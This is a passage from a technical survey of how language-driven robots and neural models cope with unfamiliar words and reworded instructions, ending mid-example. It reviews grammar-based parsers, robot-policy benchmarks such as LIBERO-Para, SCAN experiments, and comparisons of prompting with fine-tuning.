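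The researchers tested the agent with several hundred people on Mechanical Turk, retraining it after each of three batches of conversations. The test groups' goals never came up in the training conversations. By the third test group, users agreed more strongly that the robot understood them, and by the fourth they found it less frustrating. They also needed fewer turns to get their goal across for deliveries. But the robot had only two actions, which makes it much easier to guess what an unknown verb such as "report" means than if it had been taught dozens of chores.

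The method also has drawbacks. The first person to use a new word has to go through the clarification, and the agent can use the word only after retraining. If the agent learns a wrong pairing, it will misunderstand people until later conversations provide evidence against it. *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach so that a robot also learns words for what it perceives, including which objects count as a "red can".

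All of these methods make it easy to teach the grammar a synonym, and the grammar then generalises from it as well as from any other definition. But the grammar still has no lexical flexibility as defined here, because the next new verb will fail just as "clean" did.

Users can also adapt to the system by avoiding synonyms. In SHRDLURN, the block game by Wang, Liang and Manning, 100 paid players each taught the computer a private language from scratch. After each command, the player scrolled down a ranked list to find the result they wanted, so players who taught the computer well scrolled less. The researchers report that players who avoided synonyms tended to perform better, though they don't say how strong the correlation was. Some players started out using both "remove" and "discard" but settled on "remove". The best players also tended to be more concise, so consistent vocabulary may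 explain only part of their success.

When the computer in the game relied on such discipline by assuming that a new word signals a new meaning, its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.8% for the ten best players. Over all 100 players, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, and it fell for some of the less consistent ones.

### Loosening the match

A designer can let a grammar's existing rules apply to sentences that don't quite fit them, instead of adding rules for new wordings. Zettlemoyer and Collins (2007) did this for questions about air travel in *Online Learning of Relaxed CCG Grammars for Parsing to Logical Form*. They used a combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word's entry specifies what the word combines with and on which side. "One way" normally takes a noun on its right, as in "one way flights". The relaxed grammar also lets it take a noun on its left, as in "flights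 one way", but gives the parse a lower score. Other new rules supply missing words, also for a lower score. For example, the grammar can read "Boston" in "flights Boston to New York" as "from Boston".

These rules allow many more parses of every sentence, most of them linguistically dubious, and the system needs the learned costs to choose among them. On the development data, the full system got 74.4% of the questions right. Without flexible word order it got 64.0%, and without the rules for missing words it got 56.9%. With all the new rules but no learned costs, it got only 42.5%, worse than leaving out either set of rules. The system learned its costs from 4,500 training sentences, far more than a user provides in one lesson.

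Relaxed word order does not help with "clean", because the grammar still needs an entry for every word. Most of the test questions that failed to parse contained a word missing from the training data. Zettlemoyer and Collins tried to parse such questions in another pass that let the parser delete words. Their percentages imply the following counts for the 448 test questions.

| | Answered | Right | Wrong |
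|---|---|---|---|
| Without deleting words | 405 | 367 | 38 |
| Deleting words if the first pass fails | 442 | 379 | 63 |

The extra pass answered 37 more questions and got 25 of them wrong. It scores far better on a more lenient measure that gives credit for each correct detail, such as the destination. Partly correct answers may be good enough for a travel agent who can ask a follow-up question, but a robot has to act on the whole meaning, and an ignored word can reverse it. If "don't" were missing from the kitchen grammar, a robot whose parser deletes unknown words would respond to "don't wash the mug" by washing it.

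Wang, Berant and Liang (2015), in *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, use a grammar to generate programs instead of parsing the user's sentence. The grammar gives each program a single clumsy description, called a canonical utterance, such as "article that has the largest publication date". Crowdworkers then reword these descriptions in natural English, for instance as "what is the newest published article?" When a user asks a question, the system generates candidate programs with their canonical utterances, scores how well each utterance matches the question, and chooses the program whose utterance scores highest.

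The grammar can stay small because it needs only one way to express each program. The system handles other wordings by matching them to that one. The researchers trained it on 12,602 rewordings across the seven main subject areas, plus an eighth area that they added overnight, and it answered an average of 58.8% of the test questions correctly. The average fell to 36.8% when they removed what the system had learned about matching words and phrases in each area, such as "fewest" with "least number", but only to 56.9% when they instead removed a large general-purpose database of paraphrases. So most of the system's ability to handle different wordings came from people rewording sentences about the same subject. A user who has just taught a robot a new chore has no crowd of workers to do that. Later systems therefore used neural networks for much of the matching, because the networks had already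 learned synonyms in earlier training.

Rewordings of a canonical utterance are also easier than what people say unprompted. The system got 74.4% of its own calendar test set right. The researchers then asked crowdworkers to make up calendar questions and kept 181 of them. The grammar could express 95 of these, and the system answered 44 correctly, which is 46% of the 95 but only 24% of all 181. Its list of candidates included the correct answer for 80 of the 95, so, as with Voxelurn, letting the user choose from the list would have concealed many of the errors.

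The errors are more worrying than those of an exact grammar. Asked for "restaurants that have waiters and you can sit outside", the system chose restaurants that have waiter service and take reservations. A system using an exact grammar without a rule for "you can sit outside" would have found no parse and asked for help. A system that ranks candidates nearly always has a best one, and will act on it unless its designers add a threshold below which the system abstains.

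## Neural models and rewording: where the tolerance comes from and when it is lost

Unlike a grammar, a neural network can treat a new word much as it treats a familiar one with a similar vector. The argument that it will do so has three premises:

1. Words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors.
2. The network learned to turn these vectors into actions from many different phrasings.
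3. Later fine-tuning preserves both the vectors and what the network learned to do with them.

Robot policies often lose their tolerance during fine-tuning, because their designers usually fine-tune them on a single wording of each task.

### How similar vectors lead to the same action

A toy example shows why similar vectors aren't enough. Suppose a network describes each verb with three numbers and uses them to decide whether to start the faucet. It computes a score s from the numbers and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The training examples contain "wash", which should start the faucet, and "drop", which shouldn't. Two networks could learn different formulas from these examples (all numbers are invented):

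- Network A: s = 5 × first number − 5 × second number
- Network B: s = 8 × third number − 4

| Verb | Its three numbers | Probability in A | Probability in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| wash | 0.9, 0.1, 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| drop | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| clean (not in training) | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Both networks fit the training examples equally well. Network A relies on the numbers that are similar for "wash" and "clean", so it starts the faucet for "clean" even though no training example contains that verb. Network B relies on the one number that distinguishes "wash" from the other verbs, so it treats "clean" like "drop". The training examples favour A over B only if they include "clean", "rinse" or another verb for the same chore.

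A neural model can tolerate rewording because words with similar meanings have similar vectors, and training on varied phrasings makes this tolerance likely. Wang, Berant and Liang's overnight parser likewise got most of its tolerance from crowdworkers' rewordings.

A VLA inherits a great deal of linguistic variety from its language model but encounters much less while it learns to move. Park, Kim and colleagues point out in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) that standard robot datasets pair each recording with one instruction, which stays the same throughout. Fine-tuning for a particular setting narrows the range further. Each standard LIBERO suite has ten tasks with one fixed instruction each. The policy receives the same ten sentences in fine-tuning and in the test, so a policy that works like network B can get full marks.

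### LIBERO-Para

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much tolerance of rewording is left after such fine-tuning. It starts from LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks include turning on the stove, opening a drawer and putting a bowl on a plate. All ten share one starting scene, so only the instruction indicates which task the user wants. The original instructions also use a single name for each object, so the stove is always "the stove".

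The researchers kept the scenes the same and changed the instructions along two axes, action and object. The ten kinds of action change range from adding "carefully" or replacing the verb to restructuring the sentence ("Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer") and making the request indirectly, as a question or a hint. The three kinds of object change are adding a word to the object's name and two ways of replacing the name with a synonym. The axes can vary separately or together, which gives 10 + 3 + 10 × 3 = 43 types of rewording and 4,092 sentences.

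A language model wrote and checked the sentences. Fifteen people then judged a sample of 205, and a majority of them accepted 204 as requests for the same behaviour. This is much better than in the set by Li and colleagues, where a human reviewer rejected about a third. When Kim and colleagues required 12 of the 15 judges to agree, 183 sentences passed, and most of the disagreement concerned indirect requests, such as "The storage unit's middle compartment is currently shut". A person who says this may want the drawer open or may simply be remarking on it, so asking what they meant would be at most a small mistake for a robot.

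The seven model configurations all did worse on the rewordings:

| Configuration | Original wording (%) | Rewordings (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 32.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9 | 64.7 | 33.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 |
| π0.5, language part frozen | 78.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
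| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 51.9 |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. X-VLA has 0.9 billion parameters and OpenVLA-OFT has 7.5 billion, yet they score about the same on reworded instructions. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks didn't help, presumably because each extra task also came with only one wording.

Replacing an object's name with a synonym lowered success the most, by 19.8 to 51.0 points depending on the model. Rewording the action also lowered success, particularly when the new wording was indirect. Average success was 82.7% when the action wording stayed the same and about 48% when the request was phrased as a question or a hint. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between objects and actions to the small number of things a robot can do on a tabletop. Recognising "stove" is almost enough for a policy to infer that it should turn the stove on,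 but recognising "turn on" without knowing "range" gives it less information about what to do.

They also examined how the robots failed. For each task they averaged the arm's path over the successful runs, then measured each failed run's distance from that average, allowing for differences in speed. They counted a failed run as a wrong plan if it was further from the average than any successful run. By this criterion, 79.5 to 95.5% of failures were wrong plans, and the rest were failed attempts at the right task. The measure shows that the arm took a different path, but not whether it was carrying out another of the ten tasks. A grammar that lacks the word "range" would instead return NOT-SURE and leave the arm where it was.

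### Scoring harder rewordings higher

A plain success rate gives "carefully turn on the stove" the same credit as "Is the range hot yet?" Kim and colleagues therefore propose a score called PRIDE, which gives more credit for success on rewordings that are further from the original. It combines two similarities:

S_K = the average, over the content words of the original, of each word's similarity to the closest word in the rewording

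S_T = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's) / (total nodes in both trees)

The distance between the sentences is then

PD = 1 − (α × S_K + (1 − α) × S_T), with α = 0.5 by default,

and the PRIDE score for an attempt is PD if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails.

When "turn on the stove" is reworded as "turn on the range", S_K is 0.66 and S_T is 0.62, so PD = 1 − (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.62) = 0.36. Success on "carefully turn on the stove" counts for only 0.06, while success on "Is the range hot yet?" counts for 0.65. This weighting lowers π0.5's score only from 71.4 to 65.4, but it lowers VLA-Adapter's from 46.3 to 36.1 because VLA-Adapter succeeded mostly on easy rewordings.

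The worked value also shows weaknesses in the parser and the word vectors. A person would give "turn on the range" and "turn on the stove" the same structure, but an S_T of 0.62 corresponds to three edits between two four-word trees, so the automatic parser must have analysed them differently. The word similarity is also low. If the content words are "turn" and "stove", and "turn" matches itself perfectly, an average of 0.66 implies a similarity of only 0.32 between "stove" and "range". A vector based on usage reflects all the uses of a word, and "range" has many others, such as "price range". Some true synonyms therefore have vectors that are not close together even before fine-tuning.

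Later models show a similar spread. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, tested six publicly released systems on the same 4,092 rewordings. Scores ranged from 51.16% for FastWAM, which also learns to predict video, to 82.24% for UnifoLM-VLA-0, from the robot maker Unitree, although all six averaged between 96.52 and 98.10% on ordinary LIBERO. The researchers leave UnifoLM-VLA-0 out of their strict comparisons because its evaluation only approximated the official procedure. In those comparisons, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 leads with 74.26%. π0.5 scored 71.33%, almost exactly what Kim and colleagues had found.

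### Tolerance and indifference

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that VLAs seemed to cope well with rewording because they made little use of the instruction. The researchers had changed camera angles, lighting, object positions and other conditions, and found that rewriting the instruction did less harm on average than almost any other change. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 97.1% before. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the LIBERO-Object suite as it had with the original one.

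They then changed the goal, telling the policy to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where it had learned to pick up the alphabet soup. Both items were present. Success fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the policy still tended to go for the soup. Such a policy is insensitive to language, so its tolerance of rewording isn't lexical flexibility.

A policy can score highly on the LIBERO benchmark with no access to language. *MINERVA* (Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa, 2026) replaces the instruction with a table of 40 task identifiers, one for each task in the four standard LIBERO suites. The policy looks up the current task's entry and combines it with the camera images. With 0.54 million parameters, it succeeds 95.75% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a version of π0.5 with 4.1 billion parameters. A slightly larger version of the policy fell from 96.75% to 6.5% when each task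 was given another task's identifier, so the identifier does select the task.

MINERVA's performance also doesn't drop on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, but only because the researchers convert each one into the right identifier by hand. The policy has no entry for a sentence outside its table, and it doesn't treat entry 12 as closer in meaning to entry 13 than to entry 40. Its success doesn't prove that larger policies work the same way, but it does show that a policy can score highly on LIBERO without tolerating new wordings. The standard test therefore can't show whether fine-tuning has destroyed that tolerance.

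Fei and colleagues' conclusion that VLAs behave more like vision-action models is too sweeping. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) gave policies the instruction for a different task on LIBERO-Goal. The policies completed the requested task in 75.8 to 98.8% of episodes and never completed the original one. The results were probably opposite because the policies had practised ten tasks in the same LIBERO-Goal scene and needed the words to choose between them, whereas they had practised only one task in the soup scene.

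A model that follows instructions may still not tolerate changes in their wording. When Ide and colleagues added two neutral words to the correct instruction on LIBERO-Goal, the score of SmolVLA, a small VLA, fell by 61.6 points, although the model could switch tasks on request. On LIBERO-Object, two random ordinary words lowered its score by 36.3 points, while six other models lost no more than 4.5 points on average. Only some models are therefore sensitive to stray words, whereas every model that Kim and colleagues tested was sensitive to synonyms.

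### Sentences as labels

A policy can use an instruction without making much use of its meaning. It might treat the whole sentence as a label for a memorised movement, much as MINERVA treats a number. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, tested for this with nine recent policies in scenes that allow many different tasks. They measure the uncertainty that remains about the task once one has seen the scene. If K tasks have equal numbers of recordings and Kₛ of them share scene s, this is

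H = Σₛ (Kₛ / K) × log₂ Kₛ

LIBERO's four suites together have only 0.88 bits, of which LIBERO-Goal contributes 0.83 (10/40 × log₂ 10). RoboFollow has 3.78 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice between 14 equally likely tasks.

Guo and colleagues score separately whether the robot went for the right target (intent) and whether it completed the movement. In scenes about spatial relations, π0.5's intent score was 99.1% when the arrangement was familiar, but fell to 45.5% when they kept the instructions and swapped the objects' positions. The older π0 fell from 98.2% to zero. In scenes about colour, size and shape, π0.5 fell from 100% to 34.2% when both the layout and the combination of words were new.

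These tests show how much of a sentence's meaning affects the robot's movement, but they don't directly measure tolerance of rewording because they change what the robot should do. π0.5 clearly used the words, because its average intent score dropped from 55.7% to 12.3% when the instruction was empty. But it had apparently learned many of the sentences as names for particular movements in particular places.

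A better vision-language model didn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about the objects in a scene. The vision-language model inside the fine-tuned π0.5 answered 3 correctly, while Qwen3-VL, a newer model, answered 19 correctly. Yet a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL had an intent score of 6.3% after the objects swapped places. A model's existing understanding is of little use unless robot training connects it to movement.

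Park and colleagues found a similar disconnection for how-level instructions, which specify how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. They collected simulated episodes in which a VLA had failed and had another model write a correction for each. They then reran the episodes with the correction, with the opposite advice, or as a plain retry with no advice and a different random seed. Three general-purpose VLAs together recovered from 28.2% of their failures with a plain retry, but from only 12.8% with the correction and 11.8% with the opposite advice, which are not clearly different. Two models designed to follow instructions more closely also recovered most often with a plain retry.

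The researchers suspected that the cause was giving each recording only one instruction, since a sentence that stays the same while the arm moves can only label the whole task. They kept the recordings and added sentences describing the movement in each segment. After training on these, the models moved in the direction a correction specified about 84% of the time, compared with about 53% for models with the same amount of training on the original instructions, where chance is 50%. The improvement didn't extend to kinds of instruction that were rare in the new sentences. When told which end of a carrot to grasp, the retrained models did no better than chance.

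### Fine-tuning on paraphrases

If one wording per task is the problem, the obvious remedy is to use more wordings. Li and colleagues tried this with OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA. On LIBERO-Spatial, the model succeeded 85.6% of the time with the original instructions and 47.6% with a paraphrase.

They first looked for a remedy that wouldn't require training. A robot could rephrase a command several ways, compute an action for each version and execute the one closest to all the others, as a kind of majority vote. Whether this helps depends on the errors. If a* is the right action, the action for phrasing k is

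Aₖ = a* + bₖ + εₖ

where bₖ is a systematic error caused by the wording and εₖ is random. Combining several versions reduces the random part, but it removes the systematic part only if the errors for different wordings cancel out. They mostly didn't. Voting among three paraphrases gave 53.2%, far below the 85.6% for the original wording.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for another 2,000 steps on the same recordings, replacing the instructions with 210 phrasings of the ten tasks. They gave a control model the same extra training with the original instructions.

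| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial | Original wording (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Phrasings withheld from training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Extra training, original wording | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Extra training, paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

Rewording no longer reduced performance, and the control shows that the phrasings caused the improvement. The model still relied on the instruction, since it almost never completed a task when given the instruction for another one. On LIBERO-Goal, where a model can't succeed without using the instruction, the same training cut the drop from rewording from 36.8 points to 4.0. It also removed the smaller drop that OpenVLA-OFT had shown there. The training took about an hour. These results are strong evidence that the sensitivity to rewording comes largely from the data, at least for these models. Two other policies,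 CoBoVLA and GSR, address the problem with changes to the architecture instead.

The speed of the recovery suggests that the earlier fine-tuning hadn't erased the model's knowledge of English. A network could hardly learn from scratch which sentences mean the same from 210 phrasings, yet this one also handled phrasings it hadn't seen. Fine-tuning on ten sentences had probably left the similar vectors in place but produced something like network B, which doesn't use them.

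Kim and colleagues' experiment with a frozen π0.5 supports the same conclusion. They froze the part that processes images and language and fine-tuned only the part that generates movements. This version kept only half of its success when the wording changed (39.1 out of 78.6), while the fully fine-tuned version kept 73%. If damaged vectors were the main problem, the frozen version should have been the more tolerant one. Preserving the vectors helps little if the part that generates movements has learned from one wording per task.

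The evidence for the vectors themselves is less complete. The withheld phrasings mostly added polite frames and filler at the start, so a model could handle many of them without recognising any synonyms. Li and colleagues' paraphrases also left the references to objects unchanged, whereas synonyms for objects caused most of the losses in LIBERO-Para. This probably explains why OpenVLA-OFT lost only 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal in Li and colleagues' test but about 33 in Kim and colleagues'. These experiments did not test whether training on some object synonyms would help a policy handle others, such as "range" after "cooktop".

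Training a policy on more phrasings does not improve every kind of generalisation. When Guo and colleagues increased the number of wordings per task from one to five, π0.5's intent score rose from 72.8% to 79.0% in tests where objects had swapped places. The score barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.0%, in tests that combined familiar words in new ways but kept a familiar layout.

The remedy is easy to apply when a robot has a fixed list of tasks, because the recordings already exist and a language model can write the extra phrasings. It is harder to apply to a chore that a user has just explained, which comes with one phrasing and perhaps no recording.

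## Neural models and single examples

When a user explains how to wash the coffee mug, the robot receives one sentence and one program. The most direct way to teach this pair to a neural network is to continue training with it as another example. The network can learn the pair this way but often learns little about washing anything else.

### What one training pair changes

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the network fits its examples. For this lesson,

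loss = −log p(program | "wash the coffee mug")

A gradient step changes every weight slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the taught program becomes more probable for the taught sentence. But the loss formula contains no other sentence and does not mark "mug" as an argument. A network that can wash any object can therefore have exactly the same loss as one that fetches the mug whenever it reads "wash".

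A toy network shows what can follow (all numbers are invented). It only has to choose which object to fetch, in a kitchen that contains one mug and one tomato. It adds up the weights of the words in the sentence to get a score s, and fetches the mug with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Earlier training has given "mug" a weight of +2 and "tomato" a weight of −2, and every other word has a weight of 0. In such a network, a gradient step on the mug lesson raises the weight of every word in the sentence by the same amount:

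change = 0.1 × (1 − probability of the mug)

"Wash", "the" and "coffee" get as much credit as "mug". After about 1,000 repetitions of the lesson, those three words each have a weight of +1 and "mug" has +3.

| Probability of the right object | Before | After 1 step | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wash the coffee mug" | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.998 |
| "wash the tomato" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| "go to the tomato" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

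One training step has almost no effect. A thousand steps make the network nearly certain about the mug, but when the user asks it to wash the tomato, it is now just as likely to fetch the mug. It also gets worse at "go to the tomato", which it could follow before, because the training changed the weight of "the".

Training on "wash the tomato" as well would push the weights for "wash" and "the" back towards zero, because the two examples share those words but have different objects. The network can learn which word picks out the object from this contrast, which a single example doesn't provide. Voxelurn's rule induction can work without the contrast because it already has types and searches for pieces that the sentence and the program share.

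A real network has many layers, so a step doesn't spread its credit this evenly. But its loss has the same gap, and a well-known set of experiments shows how much that gap can matter.

### "Jump" and "daxy"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018; first posted in 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands paired with action sequences. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. The commands use only 13 words and the sequences six actions. Lake and Baroni trained sequence-to-sequence networks of 180 designs on parts of this set and tested them on the rest.

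| Test | What training included | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 80% of all commands | 99.8% |
| "turn left" | "turn left" on its own, and all commands without it | 90.3% |
| "jump" | "jump" on its own, and all commands without it | 1.2% |

The "jump" networks were trained on "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice", but almost never got "jump twice" right. Repeating the lone command "jump" didn't help, even though it made up about 10% of each network's 100,000 training presentations, or about 10,000 of them.

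"Turn left" did so much better because its action also appears in the answers to other commands. "Walk left", for instance, becomes LTURN WALK, so the network is trained to produce LTURN in many positions. It is trained to produce JUMP only as the complete answer to a one-word command. As a result, the network's vector for "jump" was not close to the vectors for similar commands such as "run". On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", but the closest command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15.

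SCAN differs from the washing lesson in that "jump" is a new word that has to fit into familiar patterns such as "X twice", while "wash" is a new pattern that has to accept familiar objects. A grammar handles both by filling a slot, but a neural network might handle one more easily than the other.

Lake and Baroni also tried a more natural task, translating short English sentences into French. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with the translation "je suis daxiste", to 10,000 ordinary sentence pairs. They then tested the invented adjective in eight other sentences, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". The network translated one of the eight correctly. With one or ten copies, it got none right. When the adjective was "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions, it translated all eight correctly. In this case, the repetitions barely lowered the network's score on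 ordinary sentences.

### Does SCAN test the right thing?

Bastings and colleagues (2018), including SCAN co-creator Baroni, argued in *Jump to better conclusions* that a high SCAN score doesn't prove strong generalisation, because a network can solve much of SCAN by translating the command piece by piece. They cut the connections that feed a network's earlier actions back into it, and it still scored 100% on the random test. They then reversed the task, so that the network had to recover a command from its actions. Intact networks with attention, a mechanism that weights the input words anew for each output token, scored 99.8%, but networks without those connections scored only 51.2 to 61.1%.

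A low score is also hard to interpret, because a network can give a wrong answer that is consistent with its training data. Nothing in the "jump" training data shows that "jump" is a verb. As Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) point out in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, the data, strictly speaking, allow "jump twice" to mean a single JUMP.

A few more training examples can greatly improve accuracy. When Bastings and colleagues added a single combination such as "jump around left thrice" to the training data, average accuracy on the other combinations rose to between 29.5% and 70.9%, depending on the network. Adding eight combinations raised it to between 88.0% and 99.0%. They also stopped training when accuracy on separate validation examples was highest, instead of after a fixed number of steps. One of their networks correctly translated 70.8% of the "daxy"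 sentences into French.

Scores on the "jump" test also depend on the network's design. Chaabouni and colleagues report 3.4% for an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer with two modifications, one of which let it learn to favour nearby words, reached 43.0%. An earlier network built from convolutions, which process only a few neighbouring words at a time, had reached 69.2%.

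These objections weaken SCAN as evidence about what neural networks can ever do. They matter less for a household robot, because a user's lesson is ambiguous in the same way and the user expects the robot to generalise from it anyway. The assumption that resolves the ambiguity has to come from something other than the example. Researchers have tried supplying it through the network's structure, its training, and the prompt.

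### A table of word meanings

Akyürek and Andreas (2021), in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, gave a sequence-to-sequence network a lexicon, a table that says which output token each input word stands for. At each step the network can write a token in its usual way or translate a word through the table:

p(next token is w) = g × p_net(w) + (1 − g) × Σⱼ aⱼ × L(xⱼ, w)

Here p_net is the network's ordinary prediction, aⱼ is the attention it gives to the j-th input word xⱼ, and L(xⱼ, w) is the table's entry for that word and token w. The network also computes g, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two routes.

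From "walk twice" and "run twice", the network can learn to attend to the verb, translate it, and then repeat both steps. If the table links "jump" to JUMP, the same procedure turns "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. This works even if the network has never produced JUMP in a longer sequence, because the table keeps the word's meaning separate from the patterns it appears in.

Average accuracy on the "jump" test rose from 0% to between 79% and 95%, depending on how the researchers filled in the table. Their simplest method starts from a strict rule that links a word to a token if the token appears in the answer when, and only when, the word appears in the command. The network needs such a table from the start. On COGS, a set of English sentences paired with logical formulas, a network with a ready-made table got 82% right. One that had to learn its table during training got 56%, hardly better than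 the 51% of a network without one. An ordinary network can fit the training data perfectly without a good table, so training does little to produce one.

Akyürek and Andreas also tested English-to-Chinese translation on sentences containing a word that had appeared only once in training. The score on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality, rose from 17.5 to 19.6. The gain is modest, but the test used real words and messy sentences.

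The table links single words to single tokens, so it suits new names better than new chores. It can map "tomato" to the token Tomato, but "wash" stands for a sequence of five steps with slots for the object. The network would still have to learn that pattern in the ordinary way, from one example.

### Practising on new words

Meta-learning keeps the ordinary network and changes what it practises. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated miniature language. An episode gives the network up to 14 study examples and then asks it to interpret new sentences. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so the right answer to "dax fep" would be three red circles. The loss for a query is

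loss = −log p(answer | study examples, query)

The answer to the query isn't in the study examples, so this loss directly rewards generalisation. Memorising that "dax" means red doesn't help, because the word means something else in the next episode. The network has to learn to find a word's meaning in its input and use it. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, so the network learns each new word purely in context.

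The training episodes for SCAN were created by shuffling the words' meanings. The resulting network got 0.22% of the "jump" test wrong, while the same transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% wrong. So a neural network can generalise from one use of a word without an added grammar or lexicon, if it has been trained to do so.

The meta-trained network doesn't generalise to kinds of problem that were absent from its training. It got everything wrong on a SCAN test that requires longer action sequences than those in training, and on COGS sentences with new, more complex structures. A robot meta-trained to learn new verbs for single chores might therefore fail when a user teaches it a chore that contains another chore.

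The same study suggests that a network can sometimes generalise from one example without meta-learning. Most of the COGS tests involve a noun or verb that the network has learned from one example, and the transformer with ordinary training got only 6.08% of the word-level tests wrong. COGS has a vocabulary of 876 tokens, compared with SCAN's 13 input words, so the network probably trains on enough similar words to predict how another will behave. The kitchen robot, with six primitive actions and 44 starting sentences, is much closer to SCAN.

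Pretrained language models also benefit from practice at learning words. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and Linzen (2025) fine-tuned such models on many episodes in which a placeholder stood for an unfamiliar word and the model had to write new sentences using it. The models became better at telling new words apart and at using them sensibly after one or a few examples.

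### Decomposing the command in the prompt

A language model can also solve SCAN without further training if the prompt shows it how. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) first ask the model to break a command into smaller ones. "Look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The model then translates the parts in order, with its earlier answers added to the prompt, so it can build "look around right" from its translation of "look right".

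Given prompts with eight examples of decomposition and 14 of translation, a version of GPT-3 got 99.7% right on the test with longer action sequences, where the meta-trained network had failed completely. It got 16.2% with the same translation examples but no decomposition. Its 13 errors with decomposition were slips in carrying out the procedure. For "run around right thrice", for example, it wrote a right turn followed by a run nine times instead of twelve.

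This is strong evidence that a neural model can follow compositional rules, but it doesn't test whether the model can learn a new word. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translation examples to cover every meaning in SCAN, and the model had already learned what "jump" and "twice" mean in English.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) asked whether increasing model size alone would solve the problem. In one experiment, nearly all of the roughly 21,000 training sentences concerned either calendar events or an organisation's staff. Only a handful combined the two, as in "make an event with my manager", but all the test sentences did. The researchers either fine-tuned a model on the training sentences or put those most similar to the test sentence in its prompt.

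| Accuracy on combined requests (%) | 8 combined examples | 32 combined examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5, 60 million parameters | 15.8 | 58.6 |
| Fine-tuned T5, 11 billion | 11.4 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned PaLM, 62 billion | 26.9 | 51.1 |
| Prompted PaLM, 8 billion | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Prompted PaLM, 540 billion | 4.7 | 11.7 |

Fine-tuned models didn't improve consistently with size, and larger ones were sometimes more likely to repeat familiar outputs. Asked to schedule a meeting "with my team", the smallest T5 correctly looked up the team's members, while the largest created an event titled "Team Meeting". Prompted models did improve with size, but the largest usually performed worse than much smaller fine-tuned ones.

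Part of the difficulty was choosing the examples for the prompt. When Qiu and colleagues used the correct answer to choose them, which a real system can't do, the largest PaLM model's score rose from 4.7% to 33.9%. If a user has just taught the system one relevant lesson, putting that lesson in the prompt would avoid some of this problem.

These models are old, and they were learning an unfamiliar programming notation as well as new combinations. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a cleaner comparison by giving the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either through fine-tuning or in its input. Some facts described fictional celebrities, always with the name before the description, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gave the description and asked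 for the name.

The model answered almost every question correctly when the facts were in its input, but almost none after fine-tuning, because it then always chose a name that had appeared as an answer in training, whatever the question. The toy network makes a similar error when it fetches the mug after being given the word "wash". In-context learning had a smaller advantage on statements about nonsense words. It also did better than fine-tuning in preliminary experiments with an invented mathematical procedure, especially with few examples.

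Fine-tuning matched in-context learning, and did better in some tests, when a model first wrote out what followed from the facts, including rewordings and reversals, and those sentences were added to the training data. A robot could prepare for fine-tuning similarly by expanding one washing lesson into many sentences about tomatoes and plates. But it would need to know which expansions were correct, which requires having already generalised from the lesson.

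### One definition in the prompt

Putting the lesson in the prompt avoids the gradient step, but the model may still copy the example instead of applying it. Asked to wash the tomato, it might simply repeat the program for the mug. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, measured this tendency with a miniature grammar of word endings. A prompt might contain these lines:

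- small dap = dap-il
- big trum = trum-or
- one fen = fen-um
- many pab = pab-nak
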